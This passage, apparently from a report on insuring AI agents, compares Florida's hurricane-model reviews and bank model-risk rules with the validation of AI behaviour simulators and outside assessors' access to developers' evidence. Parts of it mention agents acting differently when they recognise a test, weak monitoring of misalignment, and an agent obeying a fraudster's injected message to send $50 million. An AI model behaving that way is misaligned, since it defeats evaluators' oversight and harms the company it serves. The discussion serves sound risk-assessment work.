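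## Validating a simulator: what catastrophe models show

For more than thirty years, insurers have priced hurricane risk using catastrophe models, which simulate many years of disasters to estimate insured losses. Florida has reviewed these models since 1996. Its procedure is a useful precedent for AI because it deals with a similar difficulty. The most important forecasts concern losses so rare that nobody can check the forecasts for decades.

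### How a catastrophe model works

The calculation has four steps:

1. **Events.** The model generates thousands of artificial hurricanes, each with its own track, size, strength and forward speed. Their frequencies come mainly from the record of real storms.
2. **Hazard.** For each hurricane, it calculates the wind speed at every insured building, allowing for the terrain and the distance from the storm's centre.
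3. **Damage.** It converts the wind speed into the share of the building's value that the owner loses, which depends on features such as the age of the house and the type of roof.
4. **Insured loss.** It applies the terms of the policy. If the wind does $30,000 of damage to a house and the owner has to pay the first $6,000 (the deductible), the insurer pays $24,000.

Adding up the payments for every house gives the loss from one hurricane, and adding up the hurricanes in a simulated year gives the loss for that year. Ten invented years for one insurer might look like this:

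| Simulated year | Hurricanes | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | None | $0 |
| 2 | One | $60 million |
| 5 | Two | $30 million |
| 7 | One, very strong | $900 million |
| 9 | One | $10 million |

The average annual loss is the total loss divided by the number of years, here $1 billion ÷ 10 = $100 million. It is the amount the insurer must collect each year to pay for hurricanes in the long run, before expenses and profit.

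Ranking the years from worst to best gives the curve of loss against probability. The loss is at least $900 million in one year out of ten, at least $60 million in two years out of ten, at least $30 million in three and at least $10 million in four. A probable maximum loss is the loss at a chosen point on this curve, so the 1-in-10-year figure is $900 million and the 1-in-5-year figure is $60 million. The name is misleading, because an insurer should expect a loss of at least $60 million about once every five years.

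Real models simulate far more years. In a run of 10,000, the 1-in-200-year loss that European insurers must be able to survive would be about the 50th largest. Simulating more years makes the curve smoother, but if the modeller has underestimated how often strong hurricanes occur, the run will contain too few of them however long it is.

### What Hurricane Andrew changed

Before 1992, insurers generally set hurricane premiums by averaging their claims over the past few decades. In the ten invented years, leaving out year 7 cuts the average annual loss from $100 million to about $11 million, so an insurer whose records missed that year would charge about a ninth of what it needed. Even 30 years of claims have a 55 per cent chance of containing no 1-in-50-year hurricane. Old claims also date from when the coast had fewer and cheaper houses.

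Hurricane Andrew struck just south of Miami on August 24, 1992. It cost insurers about $15.5 billion, more than any earlier American disaster, and around ten insurers failed. Florida had seen few strong hurricanes in the preceding decades, while its coastal population had grown quickly. Applied Insurance Research, founded in 1987 and now part of Verisk, already had a catastrophe model, but few insurers relied on it. Within hours of landfall, the company told clients that losses might exceed $13 billion. Many thought this estimate was far too high until the claims came in. Over the next few years, insurers and reinsurers widely adopted simulation.

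The estimate was good evidence for part of the model. The company made it when the storm's track and strength were already known, so it tested the hazard, damage and loss steps. It didn't test the model's storm frequencies, which an insurer also needs to set a premium. Later storms also exposed errors in the models.

### Florida's standards and disclosures

When insurers began using simulations, regulators received requests for higher premiums based on software they couldn't see. In 1995 Florida's legislature created a panel of experts, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to judge the models. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) contains the current rules. An insurer that uses a model to justify its home insurance rates must use one the Commission has accepted and may not adjust the results.

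A model has to meet 38 standards in six groups:

| Group | Number | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Staff qualifications, documentation and any use of AI to build the model |
| Meteorological | 6 | Whether the simulated storms and winds fit the historical record and published science |
| Statistical | 6 | Sources of uncertainty, and whether the model reproduces past losses |
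| Vulnerability | 4 | Damage to buildings and contents, and the effect of protective measures |
| Actuarial | 8 | The conversion of damage into insured losses |
| Computer | 10 | Code, testing, security and records of changes |

The modeller must explain how it meets each standard, not just repeat the standard's wording. It must list every change since the last accepted version and show how each change to a major component affects modelled losses. It must also disclose outside reviews and any lawsuit or government challenge disputing the credibility of its American hurricane models. Qualified experts in each discipline sign a statement that the model complies.

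Each modeller runs its model on the same data on the homes covered by the state's hurricane reinsurance fund. It reports the average annual loss and the losses expected once in 5 years, 10 years and so on up to 10,000 years.

The modeller must also show which inputs matter most. In one test, it runs 300 specified hurricanes over 682 identical $100,000 houses in southern Florida. The test varies all the inputs at once, because changing them one at a time would hide how they interact. In the Commission's demonstration, knowing the distance from the storm's centre to its strongest winds would remove about 89 per cent of the variance in losses from the strongest hurricanes, but only 17 per cent for the weakest. A modeller can use such results to identify where better measurements would help.

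### The on-site review

A team of outside experts in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computer science then visits the modeller. The experts inspect the data and code and watch the modeller run the model. The Commission wants live runs so that a modeller can't recalibrate the model just to produce desirable results. Bank regulators expect a similar independent check on banks' models.

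The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Impact Forecasting, a modelling firm owned by the insurance broker Aon, shows what such a visit involves. Before the review, the firm filled in cells it had left empty in a table of annual hurricane frequencies. The team mainly wanted to know why changes to the hazard step had moved expected losses by up to 30 per cent in several counties. The firm showed the effects of its new set of simulated storms, revised terrain data and other updates. Altogether, its changes had raised the statewide average annual loss by 20.1 per cent.

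Another *Professional Team Report* (2025) covers Florida's public model, which a group of universities maintains. The model's developers had to supply two explanations, a definition and an answer that they had left out. The team also questioned their assumption that all manufactured homes are "single-wide", the narrower of the two common sizes. The developers replied that insurers' data rarely give the size, and that a home twice as large and valuable suffers about twice as much damage, so the share of value lost is about the same.

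The same team noted that the developers had used no damage observations from after 2004 to validate their predictions for interiors and utilities, but it still marked the relevant standard as met. The Commission asks the team to verify that a model complies with the standards, not to judge whether the model is appropriate. An insurer should therefore read the report as well as the verdict, because the verdict may not show a weakness that the reviewers knew about.

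### Tests against past storms

The model must reproduce known losses without bias when tested against claims from more than two insurers, including Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. The tests include hurricanes Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), plus Helene and Milton (2024) where data are available. The modeller must use the winds its own model produces for each storm, because substituting published wind measurements could hide a poor hazard step.

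Backtesting means comparing a model's past forecasts with what then happened, but these modellers already know what the storms cost, so their tests are weaker than they sound. Impact Forecasting had recalibrated its damage step using claims from Irma, Michael and Ian, so a good match with those storms would partly show that the calibration worked. OpenAI's test of its GPT-5.4 forecasts was stricter in this respect, because the researchers registered the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

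A separate standard compares the model's average annual loss with one calculated from the historical storms. The difference must be reasonable given the amount of data, which is small. The reference record covers 125 years, of which 74 had no hurricane landfall in Florida, 31 had one, 16 had two and four had three. These 75 landfalls are enough to check the overall frequency but far too few to check a 1-in-1,000-year loss.

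The Commission acknowledges this limit. Florida law requires it to decide whether models are "accurate or reliable" but doesn't define those words. The Commission takes "accurate" to mean that a model meets the Commission's standards, and accepts that this can't require an exact match with known facts. It takes "reliable" to mean that repeated runs give statistically similar results without known bias. A model the Commission accepts has passed a demanding review, but its estimate of the 1-in-1,000-year loss is still an extrapolation.

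### Trade secrets and the vote

Modellers compete with one another and wouldn't reveal their methods at a public meeting. The Commission therefore lets reviewers see everything while the modeller keeps control of the documents. Reviewers delete their confidential notes before leaving. The Commission then discusses trade secrets with the modeller in a closed session, where members receive numbered copies that the modeller collects before anyone leaves the room. State law requires a recording of the session but exempts it from public release.

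The vote takes place in public, and a model needs a majority on each of the 38 standards to pass. The modeller can appeal within 30 days, but if the appeal fails, the modeller has to wait for the next revision or review of the standards.

The Commission's weak point is staffing. In November 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The same seats were still empty in August 2026. The on-site team has specialists in all three fields, but they don't vote. A similar body for AI would need voting members, as well as advisers, who understand the evidence.

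### How narrow acceptance is

The Commission accepts one version of a model, for one purpose, until a fixed date. In a letter of June 19, 2025, its acting chair, Martin (2025), confirmed that version 3.0.0 of Verisk's US hurricane model was acceptable on the Touchstone 2025 software platform. The approval is for residential rate filings in Florida and expires on November 1, 2027. It doesn't cover commercial property, other states or Verisk's next version.

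Even a change in the surrounding software needs approval. Between June 2025 and August 2026, Martin sent Moody's 13 letters about 14 updates to the platform that runs its hurricane model, although the model hadn't changed. Most approvals took less than three weeks because Martin relied on a statement signed by the company's own experts and advice from two members of the on-site team, and didn't order a new review.

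The rules are much stricter if customers turn out to be using a model that differs from the accepted one. If the difference changes expected losses by more than 1 per cent in any postal area, the Commission suspends its acceptance immediately. The modeller then has 60 days to correct the model or lose acceptance, though it can appeal.

### How far accepted models differ

The Commission accepted six models under its 2023 standards. It reviewed each one separately and set no limit on how much they could differ, so their acceptance doesn't mean that their results agree.

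The two reviews from 2025 show that, for the same insured homes, updates raised Impact Forecasting's estimate of average annual loss by 20.1 per cent and the public model's by 0.8 per cent. The ratio between the two estimates therefore changed by about 19 per cent, so they must have been at least 9 per cent apart either before or after the updates. The Commission accepted both models in both rounds. The real gap could be much larger, especially for rare losses, where modellers have less historical data to guide them.

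Two successive versions of Impact Forecasting's model, both accepted, gave loss estimates that differed by a fifth for the same homes. An insurer with an estimated average annual loss of $100 million under the old version would have had an estimate of $120 million under the new one, without any change in its customers or the weather. Because every modeller reports results for the same homes, an insurer can compare several models before choosing one. AI developers could allow the same comparison by running a shared set of tasks through their simulators.

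### What carries over to AI

The four steps of a catastrophe model fit the example agent fairly well:

| Step | Hurricane | The example agent's severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A hurricane forms | A fraudster writes a malicious message |
| Hazard | Strong wind reaches a house | The message gets past the company's filters |
| Damage | The roof fails | The agent obeys and sends $50 million |
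| Insured loss | The insurer applies the deductible and limit | The insurer does the same, after any money is recovered |

A behaviour simulation mainly informs the damage step, much as a wind-tunnel test shows how wind damages a roof but not how often hurricanes strike Miami. The frequency of malicious messages has to come from another source. For an ordinary failure such as a duplicate payment, the event might be a timeout in the accounting software.

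Florida also requires each part of a model to be sound on its own, without compensating for an error in another part. This rule is just as useful for AI. Suppose one analyst estimates that the agent makes 2 duplicate payments per 100,000 tasks at $5,000 each, and another estimates 1 per 100,000 at $10,000 each. Both predict $1 million of losses over 10 million tasks, so comparing their predictions with last year's total wouldn't show which estimate is better. But if the insurer pays at most $5,000 per failure, the first analyst predicts that it will still pay $1 million, and the second predicts only $500,000.

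Supervised runs, disclosure of every change and closed sessions for trade secrets would work for AI with little alteration. The rule on unapproved differences would need more adaptation, because reliably detecting a 1 per cent change in a failure rate of 2 per 100,000 would take hundreds of millions of tasks. An insurer could instead require the agent's model version, instructions, tools and safeguards to match those in the simulation, and suspend reliance on the results if one of these changed.

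Florida's limit on sampling error would be expensive to copy. It requires the random error in each county's estimated average loss to be below 2.5 per cent. To estimate the agent's ordinary failure rate that precisely, a developer would need to observe about 1,600 failures, which would take 80 million simulated tasks at a rate of 2 per 100,000. For a severe failure with a rate of one in 100 million, it would take 160 billion tasks. At one cent per task, the two tests would cost $800,000 and $1.6 billion. Simulating a task takes more computation than simulating a hurricane because it requires running the agent.

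### Where the comparison breaks down

An insurer can check an AI simulator's forecasts of common failures much sooner than it can check a hurricane model, even though AI has no equivalent of the 125-year hurricane record. At 2 duplicate payments per 100,000 tasks, the agent would make 75 in about four and a half months, which equals the number of hurricane landfalls in Florida's entire record.

The missing record matters for the $50 million fraud. Hurricane modellers also have little direct evidence about the most extreme storms, but they can use the physics of wind and pressure to judge what is plausible. No comparable theory shows how often an agent that falls for a $500 fraud would fall for a $50 million one. The maximum loss is also clearer for a house, because the insurer knows the most it has agreed to pay to rebuild it. An agent's losses are capped only if the policy or a control such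 as the bank's daily limit caps them.

Catastrophe models also depend on mechanisms that change slowly. The Commission lets modellers adjust the storm record for climate change, but a modeller that adds such an adjustment to unadjusted storm data must report storm frequencies with and without it. AI developers could likewise report their forecasts with and without an assumed trend. The speed of AI development is a larger difficulty. Modellers had to apply for review under the 2025 standards by November 1, 2026, and the Commission plans to vote between May and July 2027. OpenAI released four successive ChatGPT models in about seven months, so an AI system could be replaced before a review this slow was finished.

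One answer is to review the simulator instead of each agent. Florida accepts hurricane models, and the AI counterpart is the combination of test tasks, simulated tools, graders and loss calculations. Once reviewers had accepted this simulator, a developer could run each new agent through it in days. But the simulator might not suit an agent with new abilities, such as negotiating with suppliers. A short statement that nothing important has changed, like the ones Moody's signs for platform updates, would not be enough for a new AI model.

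The most basic difference is that an agent, unlike a hurricane, may behave differently when it recognises a simulation. Watching a live run guards against tampering by the developer, but to detect this change in behaviour reviewers would also need to compare simulated and real records. Fraudsters react too. If the company blocks one kind of malicious message, they will try another, and the frequencies in the event step will no longer be accurate. Insurers face the same problem with terrorism models, whose attack frequencies depend heavily on expert judgement. For the example agent, reviewers would have to update the simulated attacks whenever criminals changed their methods, even if the agent itself hadn't changed.

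## Independent challenge and access to the evidence

Banks check their forecasts through a routine called model risk management. A "model" here is a calculation that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the danger of losing money because the estimate is wrong or misused. In an AI safety case, the simulator and the loss model produce the estimates, so a reviewer would apply the routine to them rather than to the AI agent.

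### The American guidance for banks

American bank regulators set out the routine in 2011 in SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is not binding and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result.

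The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). An insurer or an AI regulator can therefore apply the procedure only by analogy. A full loss model might well count as a model under the guidance if a bank used one, but a behaviour simulation probably wouldn't, since its agent is an AI system and its tools and grader often are too.

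The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, describes a procedure with roughly six steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The developers say which decision the model will support. Using it for anything else calls for fresh analysis.
2. **Rank the model by importance.** The rank depends on how much money rides on the output and what the bank uses it for. Unimportant models get light checks.
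3. **Test the concepts.** Reviewers examine the assumptions, the data and the design, and may compare the model with others.
4. **Compare output with outcomes.** If the errors are large or persistent, the bank adjusts or rebuilds the model.
5. **Monitor the model.** Changes in products, customers or markets can make a good model unreliable.
6. **Control changes.** The bank keeps a list of its models, documents them and names the people responsible for each task.

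Good practice at every step includes effective challenge, which means critical review of a model by experts who are competent, independent and able to force changes. A review doesn't meet this standard if the reviewer finds an error but can't get it fixed.

The guidance also covers models that a bank buys from a vendor who keeps the code secret. The bank should still learn how the vendor designed the model, what data went into it and how well it has performed. It should also compare the model's output with actual outcomes. An insurer that receives simulation results from an AI developer is in much the same position.

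### Binding tests for European insurers

Solvency II is stricter. A European insurer can calculate its required capital with a standard formula or with its own internal model, but its supervisor has to approve the internal model first. The insurer must pass these tests:

| Test | What the insurer has to show |
|---|---|
| Use | Managers rely on the model to run the business, not just to calculate capital |
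| Statistical quality | The methods are sound and the data are accurate, complete and appropriate |
| Calibration | The capital figure gives a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving the next year |
| Profit and loss attribution | The model's categories of risk explain where actual profits and losses came from |
| Validation | The forecasts fit experience and new data, and the insurer knows how far they depend on key assumptions |
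| Documentation | The records explain the design and say when the model doesn't work well |

The people who validate the model must be free from the influence of those who built it. Major changes need new approval, and an insurer that buys its model from a vendor has to pass the same tests.

Two of these tests go further than the American guidance and would suit simulated evidence. An insurer could apply the use test by asking whether the developer relies on the simulator for its own release decisions. If it doesn't, the insurer should find out why before using the simulator to set a premium. Profit and loss attribution would catch errors that cancel out, which Florida also tries to prevent by requiring each part of a model to be sound. If the example agent cost the company $1 million in a year, as forecast, but most of the money went to wrong bank accounts, the simulator would fail this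 test.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They cover how a bank identifies and ranks its models, governs them, develops and uses them, validates them independently, and limits the damage when they perform badly. They apply to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, not to insurers. But they don't exclude AI, and their definition of a model includes calculations with qualitative output, so they come closer to covering AI simulation than SR 26-2 does. They also make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. An insurer could likewise ask an AI developer which executive is responsible for the simulator.

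### Applying the steps to one claim

The developer claims there will be at most 3 duplicate payments per 100,000 tasks in 2027. An insurer wants to use the simulated rate of 2 per 100,000 to set a premium.

The simulator is used here to price one company's ordinary losses for one year, so its results can't also support a claim about fraud. At $1 million of expected losses, the simulator is moderately important. If the insurer used it to price a thousand such policies, one mistake would affect them all, and a much more thorough review would be worthwhile.

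A reviewer tests the concepts by listing the ways an agent might pay the same invoice twice and checking that each can happen in the simulation. For example, the accounting software might time out, or a supplier might send the same invoice by post and by email. The reviewer also reads a sample of records by hand to see how many duplicate payments the grader missed.

The insurer should decide what result would count against the claim before any outcomes arrive. In its first month the agent carries out about 830,000 tasks, which would produce 25 failures on average if the rate were exactly 3 per 100,000. At that rate, a count of 34 or more would occur only about 5 per cent of the time, so 34 is a sensible point to investigate. If the rate were actually 4 per 100,000, the first month's count would reach 34 a little less than half the time, but over a full year the difference between the 300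 failures expected at the lower rate and the 400 expected at the higher one would be obvious.

Monitoring then continues until the policy ends. If the company adds suppliers in a new country or changes its accounting software, the insurer asks for more runs in the new setting.

### When there are too few outcomes

The $50 million fraud is too rare for step four. At one in 100 million tasks, the company, which runs 10 million tasks a year, should expect one every ten years. But some of the stages that lead to it are common enough to check. In the earlier breakdown, a fraudster's message reached the agent once in 10,000 tasks, and the agent obeyed one message in 100. That predicts about 1,000 messages and 10 cases of obedience a year. If the company finds 40 cases of obedience in a year's records, it can tell that the forecast is wrong without waiting for a $50 million fraud.

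The remaining two stages, in which the agent prepares a huge payment and the payment passes the company's checks, would together reduce those 10 cases to 0.1 a year. Real use provides almost no evidence about these stages, so this 100-fold reduction in the forecast still depends on simulation and judgement.

A second team can estimate that factor separately. The Federal Reserve suggests this kind of comparison with other models. If one team puts the severe failure rate at one in 100 million and the other at one in 10 million, the expected loss is either $5 million or $50 million a year, and the insurer learns that it can't safely use either figure alone. The insurer learns less if the teams agree, because both may have made the same assumption.

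Reviewers can also work backwards, using what European insurers call a reverse stress test. They start with an outcome the insurer couldn't survive, such as three $50 million frauds in one year, and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. Here the failure rate would have to be 30 times the forecast. One plausible cause is a fraudster discovering a message that works every time, and the simulation may never have included such a message.

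SR 26-2 accepts that a bank may have to use a model before validating it, for example because of an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations, restrict its use or monitor it more closely. For the $50 million fraud, full validation could take many decades, so the restrictions would have to be almost permanent.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

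These steps work only if the reviewer can see the evidence. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has seen a good deal of Anthropic's evidence.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on misalignment on eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists several limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

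In October, three METR researchers reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An insurer should care about the reason as much as the verdict, because a safety argument based on limited ability no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, possibly during a one-year policy.

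METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer with only the public version might have given a discount for that monitoring.

The review, which Jurkovic and colleagues describe as relatively lightweight, relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

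METR's next assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, was deeper. Its subject is far from duplicate payments, but it shows how much of the evidence an assessor sees can be withheld from the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster.

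Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider can reasonably trust an assessor who reports that a log contains 20 failures, but needs much more trust to accept the assessor's interpretation of ambiguous evidence that nobody else is allowed to see.

Missing details matter most when a result is close to a threshold. Anthropic had said it would treat a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk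 Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If a regulator's rule or an insurer's policy depended on such a threshold, the public wording would have made the margin look wider than Anthropic thought it was.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

Developers used to give outside testers a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm inside the company before release, and too narrow, because the risk also depends on the company's monitoring. It adds that the model may recognise the test. Apollo sells this kind of expertise, but its point about monitoring is good, because testing the example agent would not reveal whether anyone reads the alerts.

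Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had received employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require some redactions but has given up its veto over publication.

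A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
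| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| What the developer can keep out of the published report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

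Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls far short of that promise. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that some may talk freely only to pre-approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

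Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in interviews only if the company formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule will keep some useful remarks out of the reports, but an insurer can do more with a company's formal statement than with a remark from an unnamed engineer, because it can hold the company to the statement.

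Transluce's work is the most relevant to simulated evidence because it will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Transluce will also publish which of its access requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. But OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they won't give an insurer a failure rate for a customer's payments.

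### Secrecy and the price of cover

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in June 2026 that if a model "cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced", in the words of Ed Pocock, its head of cyber security (quoted in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Its main example was Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had released only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gallagher Re expects insurers to charge for the uncertainty about such models, which "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both" (Risk & Insurance, 2026, *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*).

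Pocock's statement is too strong for ordinary failures. After a few months of claims, an insurer could estimate the example agent's rate of duplicate payments without anyone examining the model. It also isn't quite true that outsiders couldn't examine Mythos, since AISI had tested its hacking ability. But the warning is sound for a first policy, when there are no claims, and for severe failures, which are too harmful to learn about by waiting for claims.

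Uncertainty can make insurance much more expensive. Suppose a developer forecasts $1 million of ordinary losses a year. If the forecast could be too low by a factor of five, a cautious insurer would charge for $5 million. If an assessor with access to the evidence checks the simulator against past payments and shows that it is accurate to within a factor of 1.5, the insurer can charge for $1.5 million instead, saving the customer $3.5 million a year.

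Developers have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Past conversations and payment records also contain customers' private data.

To price duplicate payments, the insurer needs counts of failures and trials, the grader's instructions and a chance to run its own invoices through the simulator, none of which would help a rival train a better model. Disclosure is riskier for the $50 million fraud, because the most informative evidence is a list of messages that fool the agent, which would be valuable to a criminal. A sensible compromise is to let an assessor see the list and tell the insurer how many attacks worked and how much effort they took. Florida's reviewers already examine hurricane models in this way, without taking the modellers' confidential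 material away with them.

The assessor must be free to say when secrecy has affected its conclusions. METR can disclose whether a finding depended significantly on redacted material, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions limited their conclusions. If an assessor lacks that right, an insurer should give its assessment little more weight than the developer's own claims.

### Who pays the assessor

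METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, although it received free use of the company's models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment. METR says it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Outside funding avoids the conflict that rating agencies faced before 2008, when bond sellers paid for the ratings, but it doesn't remove every kind of dependence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

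METR's published work suggests that these ties haven't stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and both later reviews were also critical. Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Effective challenge requires the power to force changes, and METR may lack that power because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over the company.

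An insurer has some of that power, because it can refuse to sell a policy or charge more for it, but it rarely has METR's expertise. The two could work together. But donors who worry about catastrophes have little reason to fund a study of one company's duplicate payments, so someone with a commercial interest would have to pay for it.

A group of insurers could share the cost of assessing a simulator. If the assessment cost $500,000 and supported 100 policies, it would add $5,000 to each, which is small compared with the possible saving for the example agent. But an insurer outside the group could use any published findings for free, and a developer might switch to an insurer that asked fewer questions. If the developer or the customer pays instead, it has a reason to pick a lenient assessor, so the insurer should choose the assessor even when someone else pays.

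## How extreme losses have been underpriced

Insurers, banks and investors have several times relied on loss models and lost far more than the models predicted. The best-documented cases involve mortgages, hurricanes and cybercrime. People often cite nuclear insurance as the opposite case, in which insurers priced a rare and enormous risk well with almost no data.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

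In the early 2000s, American banks pooled thousands of mortgages, divided each pool into layers called tranches, and sold investors the right to the repayments. Junior tranches absorb the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the junior ones have been used up. The senior tranche's safety depends on default correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together.

Suppose a pool contains 100 equal mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and a default wipes out the whole loan. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If they default independently, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 1-in-20 chance of a housing slump in which 43 per cent of borrowers default, and that otherwise only 3 per cent do:

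0.05 × 43% + 0.95 × 3% = 5%

Each borrower's risk is unchanged, but the senior tranche now loses money in every slump, so its risk is one in 20. Someone who studied the loans one at a time would not notice the difference.

Banks then bought lower tranches from many pools, combined them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and divided those into tranches too. In the example, a slump would wipe out a middle tranche that absorbs the eleventh to the twentieth default. A CDO made of 100 such tranches would lose everything in the same slump, so the second round of pooling adds almost no protection.

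Rating agencies judged these securities largely by simulation. Moody's ran each mortgage through 1,250 economic scenarios. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, home prices in those scenarios rose by about 4 per cent a year on average, and the model gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall. For CDOs, Moody's had so little data on defaults that its analysts set the correlations between them largely by judgement.

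House prices then fell by roughly 30 per cent nationwide. Standard & Poor's had estimated that CDOs with its top rating, AAA, had a 0.12 per cent chance of defaulting within five years. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, about 28 per cent of them defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast.

Tranches made directly from mortgages did much better. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, but the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3 per cent on average by the end of 2013. The worst errors were in the CDOs, where estimated losses depended most heavily on correlation.

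The insurance group AIG had guaranteed about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities, mostly senior tranches of collateralized debt obligations. Its model estimated what AIG would pay if the securities defaulted, but left out the cash collateral it would owe if they merely fell in price or if its own credit rating dropped. Both happened. In September 2008 AIG ran short of cash and the government rescued it, eventually committing about $182 billion. AIG lost $99 billion that year, some of it in other parts of the business.

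In early 2006, AIG decided to stop guaranteeing CDOs backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) because lending standards had slipped, but it kept the guarantees it had already sold. In July 2007, Goldman Sachs demanded $1.8 billion in collateral under those guarantees. A reverse stress test would have revealed this risk, because anyone who asked how AIG could run out of cash would have had to read the collateral clauses.

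The rating agencies also had a reason not to examine the securities too closely, because the banks that issued them paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, when it made up 44 per cent of the company's total revenue. But fees can't be the whole explanation, because AIG, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch also misjudged the risk and lost their own money on senior tranches.

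### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana on August 29, 2005. The modelling firm RMS first estimated that the storm would cost insurers $10 billion to $25 billion, then raised its estimate to $20 billion to $35 billion four days later (*RMS Revises Hurricane Katrina Loss Estimate to $20-$35 Billion*, Insurance Journal, 2005). A presentation to actuaries by the reinsurance broker Holborn (2005) gives the other main modellers' estimates from the same day.

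| Date in 2005 | Who made the estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| August 29 | RMS | $10–25 billion |
| September 2 | EQE | $9–17 billion |
| September 2 | AIR Worldwide | $12–26 billion |
| September 2 | RMS | $20–35 billion |
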